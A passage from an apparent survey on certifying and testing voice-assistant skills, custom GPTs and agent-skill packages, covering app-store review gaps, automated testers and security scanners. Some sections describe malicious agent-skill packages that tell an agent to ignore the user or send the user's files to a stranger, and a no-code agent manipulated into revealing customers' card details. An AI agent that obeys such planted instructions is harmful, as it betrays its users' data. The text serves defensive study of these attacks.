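Google stopped every action that collected health information but approved nearly all of those with false or misleading medical claims. The numbers are small, but the likely reason for the difference is that anyone can recognise a question about a user's health, whereas a tester needs some medical knowledge to recognise a false answer. If Rosa's Medicines gave the wrong dose of furosemide, a reviewer would probably not notice. Amazon's general ban on skills that give drug doses would protect strangers better than a reviewer's judgement of each dose.

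To protect reviewers and users, the researchers made the riskier apps announce that they contained policy-violating content for testing. Google rejected some of these actions because they appeared to be unfinished tests. Amazon never rejected a skill because of the warnings, even when they also appeared in the store description. After each approval, the researchers removed the forbidden content, and they confirmed from usage records that no real users had been affected.

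### Why so many skills passed

Cheng and colleagues could not watch the reviewers work, so they inferred the reasons from the decisions and from the requests that reached their skills. Reviewers usually heard fewer than three replies. They also relied heavily on the builder's declarations. Amazon rejected a skill if its builder declared something that broke a rule, but the skill would probably pass if the builder denied it.

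Amazon approved a children's story skill that collected full names, even though the researchers who submitted it had declared that it collected no personal information and had supplied no privacy policy. The skill's interaction model included a sample phrase for giving a first and last name. Before approving it, Amazon's testers entered full names, presumably invented ones, which the skill saved to the researchers' database.

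The researchers infer that reviewers looked at the store page and listened to replies but did not check the interaction model, though a reviewer might have read the model and missed the problem. Either way, Amazon had the information it needed to question the declaration. It also had signs that one builder was submitting skills in bulk. The researchers once submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from a single account in ten minutes, and Amazon approved all 20 that day.

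Reviewers also disagreed about identical content. A skill called "Surprising Art facts" included hate speech and a comment on the user's appearance. Amazon rejected it twice, first citing a rule that no skill may contain such material and then a rule that children's skills may not. It approved the third submission, which had the same content. Google approved one copy of an action and rejected another.

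This inconsistency also causes trouble for honest builders. If Amazon gave Daniel the second explanation, he might move his skill out of the children's category and think he had solved the problem.

### Violations already in the store

The test skills show what reviewers would let through, but not how often other builders published similar ones. To look for real violations, the researchers manually tested 755 of the 3,401 skills in Alexa's children's category. They chose skills with a privacy policy or an average rating below three stars because these seemed most likely to have problems.

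The researchers found 31 skills with violations. Eighteen appeared to collect personal information, nine advertised something or sent children to content outside Alexa, and four asked for positive ratings. Another 34 skills were broken. About 4% of the sample had violations and about 5% was broken, but the rates for the whole category were probably lower because of how the researchers chose the sample. On Google, they tested all 114 children's actions and found one violation, an action that asked for the user's name.

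The 31 skills came from all kinds of builders, and the study doesn't record which tools they used. At least one skill's name, "Mrs. Howard Classroom", suggests that a teacher built it. That skill asked "would you tell me your name", which a teacher might well consider a polite question.

A published skill that violates policy does not necessarily reach many people. The researchers tried ten invocation names, each shared by several skills, and Alexa opened the skill with the most reviews each time. Of the five skills named "Simon Says", it opened the one with 7,255 reviews, while the least popular had 13. A skill that shares its name with a more popular one may therefore reach few people, although they can still open it from its store page.

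### What users expected, and what the companies said

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 101 Alexa users and 102 Google Assistant users in the United States. 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said they "definitely" or "probably" trusted the company, Amazon or Google respectively, to detect inappropriate content. More than nine in ten in each group wanted the company to reject bad apps before publication rather than afterwards.

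Parents did not always check skills themselves. A third of the 36 Alexa users with children under 13 said that, at least half the time, they tested children's skills extensively before enabling them, as did 48% of the 31 Google users with young children. These groups are small, but the answers suggest that a weak review could leave some children's skills without any careful check.

Amazon told the researchers that it had added certification checks. Google said it would keep improving its processes, removed the action that asked for a name, and paid the researchers a reward for reporting that action and another weakness. The study ended before anyone could measure the effect of Amazon's new checks. The study's figures cover 2019 and 2020, and Google's store has since closed.

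### Is the job possible without the code?

Seymour, Coté and Such argue that the design of these platforms makes certification seem intractable. A reviewer who doesn't have the code can find out what a skill does only by talking to it. The interaction model is of limited help because it lists the intents without showing their order. "Order taxi" may make sense only after the user has supplied an address, so a tester who tries each intent separately will get errors or misleading replies.

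The simplest example is a coin-flip game in which the user guesses, can change the guess any number of times, and then confirms it. Even this game has four states and five permitted moves between them. In a quiz, the tester might need to know the answers to continue. Context also matters, because a sentence promoting a magic sword is part of the story if the sword exists only in the game, but an advertisement if a shop sells it.

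Testing software can try more conversation paths than a human reviewer, but it has to interpret each of the skill's replies before it can choose what to say next. It also has trouble telling acceptable questions from requests for private data. A skill may ask for a place name to give a weather forecast or to find out where the user lives, and the slot could look the same in both cases.

Hidden code limits what reviewers can find, but Amazon could have caught far more violations without seeing the code, especially those in a skill's first reply. Google reviewed actions under much the same constraints and still stopped 61% of the test apps, including every children's action with unsuitable content.

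Access to a skill's code helps only if someone examines it. Amazon already had the code for 203 of the 234 test skills on its computers, because they ran on the hosting it provides with its skill-building tools. Cheng and colleagues propose that platforms require builders to let reviewers read the code. Software could then trace personal data through the program, as SkillScanner does. Reviewers would still need other evidence to judge whether a medical claim was true.

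Seymour, Coté and Such also suggest that builders supply a machine-readable map of the conversation. Testers could then visit every state without guessing. A builder who uses a visual editor has already drawn such a map, so this requirement might be easier for Daniel to meet than for a programmer. But a fixed map could discourage new ways of talking to a skill, and testers could not use it to predict a language model's replies.

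### Changes after approval

A builder who changes an Alexa skill's interaction model has to submit the skill for certification again, but changes to the back end need no new review. Amazon locks the code of skills it hosts during review and unlocks it after approval.

The interaction model limits what such a change can do, because a skill with no suitable slot can't capture the answer to a new question. But Cheng's group showed that this limit can fail when reviewers accept a model broader than the skill needs. The group submitted a children's skill that asked only for a first name but could also capture surnames and places. After Amazon approved it, they changed the question and collected a full name in their own test, then deleted the data.

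After the first review, Amazon kept testing newly published skills for about seven weeks, according to *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (Le, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It removed many of the test skills that the researchers had altered, but missed some.

*Mitigations*, a web page from Cheng's research group, recommends reviewing every change. This would stop a builder from swapping an approved answer for a forbidden one, but it would also delay corrections. If a review took two weeks, users could keep hearing a wrong dose until it ended. Amazon would need to let builders withdraw a faulty answer immediately, even if the replacement had to wait for review.

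Reviewing each code change would still miss new information that comes from elsewhere, such as a pharmacy's database. Seymour, Coté and Such accept that hosting code on the platform would not remove this problem, but they think it would make the problem less likely, because new content would have to fit the conversation that reviewers had already approved.

Amazon comes closer to full review with Blueprints skills, because it runs their back end and reviews each edit to a published skill.

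### What builders say about certification

Reviewers' decisions look different to the developers who receive them. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers, half professionals and half hobbyists. They used the first three interviews to refine their questions and analysed the other 27.

The developers agreed that ordinary features usually passed without trouble, while unusual ones caused problems. One said reviews sometimes took a day or two and sometimes two weeks. Another described rejections over features that had been in a skill for two years and had passed many earlier reviews. A developer who submitted a skill in several countries found that the French review team objected to one point and the Mexican team to another, while no other team had noticed either.

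Some rejections came from testing at the wrong moment. One developer's booking app depended on current availability, so if a tester tried it when everything was taken, it could not make a booking and might seem broken. Another developer had built features that Amazon was still developing, and found that the certification team knew nothing about them.

Professionals sometimes got help through contacts at Amazon, whom they had often met at conferences. Hobbyists rarely had such contacts. They also submitted too few skills to see a pattern, so they tended to blame themselves for a rejection. Some valued certification as feedback on their code. Daniel would probably react the same way. He might also wrongly conclude from an approval that Amazon had checked his doses.

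Slow, unpredictable reviews gave developers a reason to avoid them. Several designed their updates to change only the back end, because back-end changes needed no approval. They wanted to save time rather than hide anything, but reviewers saw less of what users heard as a result. A stricter process could make this worse if it were also slower and less consistent.

The developers also felt that Amazon and Google left them with the legal risk and little help with it. They knew a skill's privacy policy was their responsibility but avoided writing one from scratch. Some copied policies from online, linked to a client's general policy or adapted a template from Google. None reported worrying about penalties for an inadequate policy. Several thought the data they used was not personal enough to matter, including one who reasoned that Amazon already had the user's email address.

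One professional developer believed that Amazon examined popular skills more closely and might put little-used ones through only a few automated checks. If so, Seymour and colleagues point out, studies that count every skill equally may overstate the harm to users. But the developer was guessing about Amazon's internal process. The interviews are good evidence of how certification affected these 27 people, but much weaker evidence of how Amazon decides.

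### The rules for Alexa+ add-ons

Amazon has written new certification rules for Alexa+, but few builders can use them yet. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* describes the programme as open to "select partners".

An add-on goes through four stages. During development, the builder can change anything. During review, the builder can follow its progress or withdraw it but cannot edit it. Once Amazon certifies the add-on, the builder can make it live immediately or wait. According to Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons*, an add-on that fails returns to development with a "detailed and actionable failure report". If the reports are as good as Amazon promises, they could make rejections less confusing than the ones skill developers described.

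Builders have to do more checking themselves before they submit. All tests must pass, and they must have tested the add-on on the relevant kinds of device. Amazon provides a tool that checks add-ons built on the Model Context Protocol against the certification checklist, so builders can find some faults before review.

Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* lists preliminary criteria for these add-ons and says that final ones will follow before general release. An add-on must complete the tasks it offers, work with accessibility features such as captions, and have no serious defect that leaves the user unable to continue. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* also require that users always know what they are committing to.

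Amazon's *Functional Requirements* turn these aims into tests. Every example phrase on the store page has to work. If someone books a table for four on Friday at seven and then says "Actually, make it Saturday", only the day should change. When no table is free, the skill should suggest another day. Many reliability problems in ordinary skills would count as failures under these rules.

Some of the content rules address weaknesses that the 2020 test exposed. Amazon rejects add-ons that request information unrelated to their purpose, including through open text fields. It also bars add-ons aimed at children. Add-ons must name the source of any factual information, which a listener like Rosa could then check. They may not pass users' questions to another company's language model without adding anything useful. Rosa's Medicines would still fail review because it includes drug doses.

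The rules on later changes are less clear. Amazon tells builders to test updates and submit them for certification, and its *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle* requires them to redeploy an add-on when they change its tools. But the code behind a tool can change while its name and inputs stay the same. For example, a hotel search could start listing the owner's hotels first. Neither page states whether such a change needs a new review.

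Amazon can suppress a published add-on that falls below its standards, but only if someone notices the problem. In a "soft suppression", the add-on leaves the store but keeps its certified status, and the builder cannot edit it. Builders can also request a soft suppression to withdraw a faulty add-on quickly. In a "hard suppression", the add-on returns to development and must pass certification again.

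The approval rates from 2020 should not be applied to Alexa+, which has different rules and, so far, a much smaller group of builders. The new rules are not evidence of better enforcement, because Amazon approved all 234 test skills even though its written rules already prohibited what they did.

### Custom GPTs and ChatGPT apps

OpenAI is in a better position to review a custom GPT than Amazon is to review a skill, because the builder's instructions and reference files are on OpenAI's system. A reviewer there could read everything Daniel had written.

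A reviewer could not determine how the GPT behaves only by reading its instructions, because its replies vary. The reviewer would also have to test it repeatedly, and again whenever OpenAI replaced the language model.

OpenAI can read the text of GPTs, but this has not kept rule-breaking ones out of its store. Ogundoyin and colleagues classed about half of the medical GPTs they tested as breaking OpenAI's policies. They relied on names, descriptions and suggested questions, all of which OpenAI could read without starting a conversation. Some of the classifications may be wrong, but hidden code cannot explain why so many apparent violations remained public.

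A GPT that calls an outside service has the same weakness as a skill, because the service's owner can change what the service returns. Review can still cover part of such a system, as it does for ChatGPT apps, which connect to outside servers. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked whether adding or removing a tool required a new submission. A reply signed "Mark G." explained that ChatGPT keeps a reviewed copy of the tools' names and descriptions. The builder has to submit a new version of the app for review to change them.

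That copy doesn't include what the tools return. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another thread on the forum, the list of tools is fixed when the builder submits the app, but requests still go to the builder's live server. A pharmacy's app could therefore pass review with a tool called "look up dose" and return a different dose the next day. The new dose might be correct because Rosa's doctor had changed her prescription, or it might be a typing error that could harm her. The approved description would be the same in both cases.

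## Automated testing of published skills and agents

Dynamic testing checks a skill by conversing with it and examining its answers. Amazon's reviewers may hear only two or three of a skill's replies, and its builder can change them the day after approval. A testing program can talk to the same skill for ten minutes, move on to thousands of others, and repeat the tests a month later. Unlike SkillScanner's static analysis, dynamic testing doesn't need the skill's code, so both Amazon and outside researchers can do it.

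### How a program talks to a skill

These programs usually type to the skill through a simulator that Amazon provides for developers. If Daniel had published Rosa's Medicines, a testing program would work roughly like this:

1. It opens the skill with a phrase from the store page.
2. It classifies the reply. Is this a question, and if so, what kind of answer does it need?
3. It chooses an answer and sends it.
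4. It records where that answer led and which other answers it has not tried yet.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the skill closes, then opens the skill again and tries a different answer.
6. It compares everything the skill said with a list of rules.

Steps 2 and 3 are difficult because a skill that gets an unsuitable answer may apologize or close, and the program then never hears what comes after that question. Young, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *SkillDetective*, describe a tool that follows this loop. *SkillDetective* distinguishes five main kinds of question from plain statements. Here is how it might handle some invented lines from Daniel's skill:

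| Kind of reply | Example | What the program sends |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Have you taken your tablet?" | "Yes", then "no" in a later conversation |
| Instruction | "Say 'list' to hear your medicines." | "List" |
| Selection | "Do you want doses or times?" | Each option in turn |
| Open-ended | "What is your name?" | A name from a made-up user profile |
| Mixed | "I know metformin and furosemide. Which one do you want?" | Each medicine in turn |
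| Statement | "Metformin is for diabetes." | "Exit" and "stop", because this route has ended |

### Why three conversations are not enough

A skill that offers four choices at each of five turns has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible routes. Three trial conversations cover about 0.3% of them. At one minute per conversation, a program would need about 17 hours to try them all.

Testers need far fewer conversations if they don't try every route. If the skill asks the same five questions whatever the user says, and each has four possible answers, four well-chosen conversations can include all 20 answers. Those four would reveal any answer that always causes trouble, but they could easily miss a fault that depends on a combination of answers, such as a wrong dose that Rosa hears only if she picks furosemide and later says it is evening.

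A coverage figure therefore depends on what the researchers counted. The figures below are based on distinct replies or states, not on the routes to them. A tool that triggered every reply in a skill could score 100% without having tried most of the routes.

### Grammar rules and learned answers

*SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that uses grammar rules to recognise questions and produce answers. The tool analysed 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions. Of these apps, 1,141, just under 4%, asked for private information without following the platforms' requirements.

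Sixty-eight skills also kept listening after the user told them to stop. A skill designed for voice masquerading would do this, but a builder who mishandled "stop" could cause the same behaviour by accident, so it isn't proof of spying.

SkillDetective relies less on hand-written rules. Its developers trained it on 18,641 question-and-answer pairs from skill templates on GitHub. It represents each conversation as a tree, with the skill's replies as nodes and the user's answers as branches. It follows one branch to the end, then restarts the skill and takes the next. It also transcribes recordings and reads text in pictures. In one children's skill, a request for the child's name appeared only in a recording.

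Restarting so often takes time, and SkillDetective spent an average of 14 and a half minutes on each skill in its thorough mode, which the researchers used for children's and health skills. For most others, they used a faster mode that took about five minutes per skill and went no more than seven replies deep. When they tested the thorough mode on 164 skills, the average tree was more than eight replies deep, so the faster mode probably missed the ends of many conversations.

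The researchers argue that this matters little because most violations come early. Their results partly support this claim, since 19 of the 34 children's skills that collected personal data asked for it in their first reply.

Young's group compared their tool, SkillDetective, with SkillExplorer, which they rebuilt from its published description because its code was not available. They first mapped two sets of skills by hand. On 64 simple skills, mostly ones that read out facts, both tools reached about 87% of the replies. On 100 more complicated skills, SkillDetective reached 92.1% and the rebuilt SkillExplorer 78.5%.

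A testing tool has to recognise a request for personal data as well as reach it. Of those 100 skills, 61 were still collecting personal data when the researchers checked by hand. SkillDetective caught 50 of them and the rebuilt SkillExplorer caught 41. To rule out exploration as the cause, the researchers also gave SkillDetective's rule checker the replies they had collected by hand, and it still recognised only 54 of the 61. Most of SkillDetective's 11 misses therefore seem to come from failing to recognise a request for data, and only about four from never reaching it.

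### What 6,079 flagged skills had done

SkillDetective checked 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions between 2020 and early 2021. It flagged 6,079 of the skills (11%) and 175 of the actions (3%) for breaking at least one rule.

Most of those violations were on the store page. The tool found requests for positive ratings in 3,452 skill descriptions, but in only 21 skills' conversations. It also found 1,709 health skills without the required medical disclaimer. A program can find both problems without talking to the skill. The conversations revealed 1,362 violations, still far more than a team of people could have found by hand in the same time.

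The sample included skills from every kind of builder, and the researchers did not record which tools each builder used. One developer, ButtonPushApps, published 305 of the skills that asked for positive ratings. This is another sign that standard text can spread a violation, but it doesn't show whether the developer used a low-code tool.

### Drawing a map of the skill

In a tree, two routes to the same question produce two branches, and the program explores both. VITAS, a tool from 2022, instead uses a finite state machine, which maps the situations a skill can be in and the inputs that move it from one to another. If "yes" and "next" both lead to the same menu, the map shows one menu with two arrows pointing to it, so VITAS needs to explore that menu only once.

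According to its project page, *Vitas* builds this map while it talks to the skill. It weights each possible input, based partly on how often it has already tried that input, and sends the one with the highest weight. Its developers tested 41,581 Alexa skills with it and reported weaknesses in 51.29% of them.

VITAS compares the wording of replies, not their meaning, so if a film skill offers "another movie" once and "another one" the next time, VITAS adds two states to the map and tests both. Some of the inputs it picks are also strange. When a horoscope skill asked for the user's zodiac sign, VITAS's candidate answers included "transform", "confidence" and "reinforces".

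A language model can solve both problems. *Model-Enhanced LLM-Driven VUI Testing of VPA Apps* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elevate, which combines GPT-4 with a state map. GPT-4 decides whether a reply means the same as one already on the map, suggests sensible answers, and chooses the answer most likely to lead to a new state. Ordinary software stores the map and checks the model's decisions. For example, if the model picks an input that the skill has already failed to recognise, the software prompts it to choose again.

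The map matters as much as the language model. In a fuller evaluation, *VUI Testing of VPA Apps via Behavior Model-Enhanced LLM Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose 50 complex skills and let each tool test every skill three times, for up to ten minutes each time. They also tested plain chatbots, which used the same language models as Elevate but had no map:

| Tester | Average coverage of states | Average number of problems found |
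|---|---|---|
| Elevate with DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 77 |
| Elevate with GPT-4 Turbo | 82% | 71 |
| VITAS | About 70% | 53 |
| Chatbot with DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35 |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 19 |

The older, rule-based VITAS beat both chatbots, so a capable language model is not enough without a record of which parts of a skill it has already visited.

Because the back-end code was hidden, Li and colleagues calculated these percentages from the states that at least one tester had found, not from all the states in the skill. A branch that every tester missed does not count against any of them, so true coverage could be lower. The figures are also not comparable with SkillDetective's 92.1%, which was based on maps that people had made.

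Sensible answers can also miss faults. The two versions of Elevate together found 84% of the problems that any tester found, and the cruder tools found the rest, partly by giving odd answers. When a chatbot asked a celebrity impressions skill "What's the time?", the skill closed without responding. Elevate chose Arnold Schwarzenegger and missed the fault. Rosa might well ask her medicine skill for the time, so a good test should include some answers that don't fit the skill's question.

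### When is a closed skill a broken skill?

Li and colleagues also ran Elevate and VITAS on 4,000 Alexa skills that had at least one user rating. Elevate, using DeepSeek-R1, found 3,541 problems, and VITAS found 2,878. The most common were unexpected exits and skills that did not start. Only 79 skills improperly asked for private information.

The definition of an unexpected exit includes skills that close without saying something like "goodbye". If Rosa's Medicines told her when to take her metformin and then closed, it might count as faulty, even if that was all she wanted. Elevate's list of common problems comes largely from earlier work such as VITAS, so VITAS's 51.29% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

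Users may take these exits more seriously than that example suggests. Li and colleagues asked 40 people to rate ten of the problems for severity from 1 to 5, and the four unexpected exits all scored 4.4 or more. Improper requests for private information scored even higher. But every problem scored above 4, so the ratings don't help much in deciding which to fix first.

Testing with Elevate cost about 13 cents per skill at GPT-4's prices at the time, so Amazon could have tested 100,000 skills for around $13,000. The researchers had removed 36,050 skills without ratings, so the skills in the sample were more popular than those in the store as a whole. The sample probably excluded skills that beginners made for a few friends.

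### What these tools can't hear

None of the four tools would catch Daniel's most dangerous mistake. If Rosa's Medicines read out last month's dose, the conversation would still run smoothly, and the skill would say goodbye without having asked for private information. Young's group deliberately left misleading information out of SkillDetective's checks because it would be hard to judge without a person.

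A tester needs to know the right answer to recognize a wrong one. Daniel knows Rosa's prescription, but Amazon doesn't. A low-code tool could let him upload her current medication list. The tool could then explore the skill as Elevate does and compare every dose the skill gives with the list. This would catch a typing error or a branch that leads to the wrong medicine, but not a change of dose that Daniel hadn't heard about.

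Typing to the simulator bypasses speech recognition, so the program cannot detect that Alexa hears Rosa's "metformin" as "met for men". SkillDetective also could not test skills that require users to sign in.

Outside testers depend on the platform's cooperation too. Google blocked automated logins, so Young's group signed in through another website until Google closed that route. Amazon and Google could run the same tests on their own systems without this problem, and SkillDetective's developers recommend that they do so before a skill goes live.

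### Agents that answer differently each time

A tree or map of a skill's conversations works best when the skill has a limited number of replies. A custom GPT accepts any sentence and can give different answers to the same one, so no tester can map every possible conversation.

Ogundoyin's group has checked custom GPTs against rules in two other ways. In the 2026 medical study, they compared the GPTs' names and descriptions with OpenAI's policies. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it tests only what the builder advertised. In the 2025 study, they tested the GPTs' behaviour by sending them forbidden requests, though this covers only the requests the researchers thought of.

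With either method, testers need to repeat each test and report a pass rate. Failures are easier to interpret than passes. One forbidden reply proves that the GPT can give it, while a run of acceptable replies only limits how often it is likely to give a bad one. The number of trials determines how tight that limit is. These ranges come from a standard statistical formula, the Wilson interval, and assume that the trials are independent:

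| Result | Observed pass rate | Likely range of the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 passes out of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 18 passes out of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 passes out of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

A perfect score from five trials is therefore weaker evidence than 180 passes out of 200, even though the percentage is higher.

Testers must also decide how to divide their trials among questions. With 200 trials, Daniel could ask about metformin 200 times, or ask 40 different questions five times each. If he asked only about metformin, he would learn a lot about that question and nothing about the other 39. Asking all 40 would cover much more, but he could not treat the results as 200 independent trials. If the agent always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, the repeats would add nothing, and he would have only 40 independent results.

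An average can also hide a dangerous answer. On the medical study's scale from 0 to 1, a GPT that gave four perfect answers and one worthless one would average 0.8, the same as a GPT that gave five fairly good answers scoring 0.8 each. A patient would be much safer with the second, so for medical questions testers should report the worst answer as well as the average.

### Scanning agent skills before people install them

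Agent skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that ChatGPT plugins can contain. They are the best place to see what a check before publication could achieve, because a scanner, unlike the reviewer of an Alexa skill, can usually read the entire package.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected agent skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. Neither marketplace required a security review. Removing duplicates, very short packages and non-English packages left 31,132 skills to scan.

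Their scanner first uses fixed rules to look for warning signs, such as code that reads passwords or instructions to ignore what the user says. A second set of filters looks for problems such as invisible text. If either finds something, a language model reads the whole package and decides whether the concern is justified.

The scanner flagged 26.1% of the packages. Liu and colleagues call all of these vulnerable, a term they use for everything from deliberate data theft to minor carelessness, such as not specifying which version of a software library to install. Only 5.2% of the packages had features that strongly suggested bad intentions.

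About 89% of the packages contained only written instructions, and those with scripts had roughly twice the odds of a weakness, which is encouraging for people who can't program. But instructions alone can still be dangerous, since a package could tell the agent to secretly send the user's files to a stranger.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 packages

To measure the scanner's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 packages by hand. Precision, the share of flagged packages that really had a weakness, was 86.7%. Recall, the share of weak packages that the scanner flagged, was 82.5%. If those rates hold for the whole collection, 1,000 packages would divide up like this:

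| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a weakness | 226 | 48 | 274 |
| Has no weakness | 35 | 691 | 726 |
| Total | 261 | 739 | 1,000 |

The first row starts from the 261 packages the scanner flagged. Of these warnings, 86.7% are correct, which gives 226. These 226 are 82.5% of all the weak packages, so there must be about 274, of which the scanner misses 48.

A package picked at random would have a 27% chance of being weak. Among packages that passed the scan, the chance would fall to 6.5%. The scan would also wrongly stop 35 authors, but it still seems worthwhile if they can ask a person to review the decision.

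The table's figures are less precise than they look. The recall figure is based on 63 vulnerable packages, of which the scanner caught 52. The Wilson formula gives a range of 71% to 90% for recall, wider than the margin of about five percentage points that Liu and colleagues report. The language model's verdicts also vary, and 94.5% were the same in all three runs. Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of packages are vulnerable.

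The fixed rules alone caught more of the weak packages (91.2%), but only 71.4% of their warnings were correct. Adding the language model removed many false warnings but also some correct ones. A marketplace with enough reviewers to check the extra warnings might prefer the rules alone.

### Malicious packages are much rarer

Precision falls sharply when a scanner looks for something rare. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for packages that did something harmful when run. They confirmed 157 among 98,380, about 16 in every 10,000, according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

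Suppose a scanner looked only for these, with the same 82.5% recall, and wrongly flagged harmless packages at the same rate as in the 200-package test (8 out of 137). In 10,000 packages, it would catch 13 of the 16 malicious ones and raise about 580 false alarms. Only 2% of its warnings would be correct, even though its error rates had not changed.

The security company Snyk also separated malicious skills from careless ones. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found at least one critical problem in 534 of 3,984 agent skills (13.4%) and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Their scanner's most serious checks caught 90% to 100% of the malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular skills. But the researchers had found the 76 by reviewing skills that the scanner had flagged, so a high detection rate was almost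 guaranteed and doesn't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

A narrower check compares what a package does with its description. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, give the example of a package that is described as reading and analysing some files, but whose code also reads a secret key and sends it to an outside server. They examined 4,556 agent skills that contained code and found undisclosed behaviour of this kind in 9.4%.

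Their tool had a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 96.5%. These figures are more reliable than those for the first scanner, because people reviewed all 4,556 packages, including those that the tool had passed. The method doesn't need to work out an author's intentions, so a beginner who forgot to mention a connection to a weather service would get the same warning as a malicious author. The beginner could fix the problem by adding a sentence that mentions the connection.

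### A harder test for the scanners

Later in 2026, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues) tested scanners on confirmed malicious packages for OpenClaw, an open platform for AI agents. Some came from an attack in which criminals got 1,184 malicious packages past the submission checks of the platform's marketplace. Scanners that only matched known signs of malware, or only interpreted the text, missed up to 89% of the malicious packages.

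An attacker can spread harmful behaviour across several files, each of which looks harmless on its own. For example, the instructions might have the agent collect some information, a script might store it, and a settings file might hold the address to send it to.

Hossain and colleagues therefore add dynamic testing. They run suspicious packages in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and record which files each one opens and where it sends data. These records can provide evidence that a suspicious package is harmful. But they run a package only if both their own first check and a marketplace scanner have flagged it, so a harmful package that either one missed is not tested in the sandbox. A package programmed to start doing harm after a month could also show no sign of it during the test.

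Newer scanners do better on some collections than on others. In September 2026, Ou and colleagues tested theirs on three benchmarks using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. It scored 0.966 and 0.905 on two of them, but only 0.807 on the third, which consists of malicious packages that researchers found in real marketplaces. It was still the best of the scanners they compared. Marketplace owners would probably get results closer to 0.807.

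### Testing and proof

All these methods can miss problems. Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement in every case that a precise description of the system allows.

A skill drawn in a visual editor would be a good candidate for model checking. Daniel might require that Rosa's Medicines never tell Rosa to take a once-a-day tablet if the variable "lastTaken" already holds today's date. A program called a model checker could then test this rule against every block and every relevant combination of values in his drawing. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

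The maps that VITAS and Elevate make show only what the skill did during the test, so a proof based on such a map would not cover a branch that the tester never reached. The proof needs the actual drawing or code, which the builder or the owner of the low-code tool has but an outside researcher usually does not.

No published study appears to have formally verified a complete conversational agent built by an end user. The closest work is on agent skills, which package code with written instructions. Hossain and colleagues mention tools that apply formal methods to the code, but point out that these tools can miss attacks hidden in the instructions.

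Even a correct proof would not protect Rosa from every error. Alexa could still mishear her, and "lastTaken" could still hold a wrong date. Daniel might also have proved the wrong property, for instance by forgetting that one of her medicines is due twice a day.

With an instructed agent, the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible answer about medicines, let alone a list of everything the language model might say. Daniel could still have someone verify the ordinary code around the model. If that code took the dose directly from a database and spoke it in a fixed sentence, a proof could establish that Rosa would never hear a dose that was not in the database, but not that the model had identified the right tablet.

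## Limits in the tool, warnings to users and legal responsibility

Reviewers and testing programs look for mistakes a builder has already made, but a building tool can prevent some of them. If a template can't store what Rosa says, Daniel can't collect her health information by accident, and no reviewer needs to check whether he has. While a skill is running, users can learn from a warning who is asking for their information. If those safeguards fail and someone gets hurt, the law determines who is responsible.

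### Limits in the building tool

A tool can limit builders in several ways, and each leaves a gap, as these invented examples show:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A template that can't collect data | The skill keeps a record of Rosa's tablets | Daniel types the wrong dose |
| A separate permission for each kind of data | A skill that needs only a postcode reads Rosa's full address from her account | The skill asks for her address aloud |
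| Blocked topics | Daniel publishes an answer containing the word "dose" | The filter misses "one with breakfast" |
| Private sharing by default | Strangers hear advice meant for Rosa | Someone forwards the link |
| An administrator's approval | A care home's skill goes live before anyone else has read it | The administrator doesn't know the right doses |

Alexa's permissions are fairly precise. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve, with separate permissions for a first name and a full name, and for a postcode and a full address. But they only control access to a user's Alexa account. One Alexa user interviewed for *Privacy by Voice* (Sabir, S.B. and colleagues, 2026) objected that third parties could get round the privacy settings "by just asking you directly".

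They also don't cover accounts with other companies, as the sign-in tests by Edu and colleagues showed. Zhang and colleagues published the example of MapNav, a skill that calculated the distance between two places. Once a user had linked a Google account, the skill's code could get their full name and email address as well as their location.

Written instructions don't restrict an agent the way limits in the tool do. The security company Tenable built an agent with a no-code tool and got it to reveal several customers' records, including credit card details, against its core instructions. An agent with no connection to those records can't reveal them, whatever a user says to it.

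### An administrator's approval

In an organisation, someone other than the builder can decide whether a skill goes live. Amazon allowed this with Alexa for Business Blueprints, which it has since closed. Anyone in an office could fill in a template and submit the skill using an identifier from the company's IT administrator. The administrator then reviewed the content and enabled the skill for the company's shared speakers and enrolled users. The templates suited questions such as "What's the guest Wi-Fi password?"

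This kind of approval can catch errors that Amazon's store reviewers would miss. A care home's manager could compare each answer with the residents' prescriptions, and a question-and-answer template has no hidden code to check. But the person who approves a medicine skill needs to know about the medicines. An IT administrator might check only that the skill looked harmless and leave the doses to the nurse who typed them.

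In Microsoft Copilot Studio, a low-code tool for building agents within organisations, administrators can limit how many people a builder can share an agent with, require users to sign in, and block connections to particular services. They can also quarantine an agent while they review it. If a builder chooses "No authentication", which lets people use the agent without signing in, Copilot Studio shows a warning during design and again at publication.

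These controls depend on the settings that administrators and builders choose. Microsoft (2026) describes ten common mistakes, of which these six would matter most in a care home. The examples are invented:

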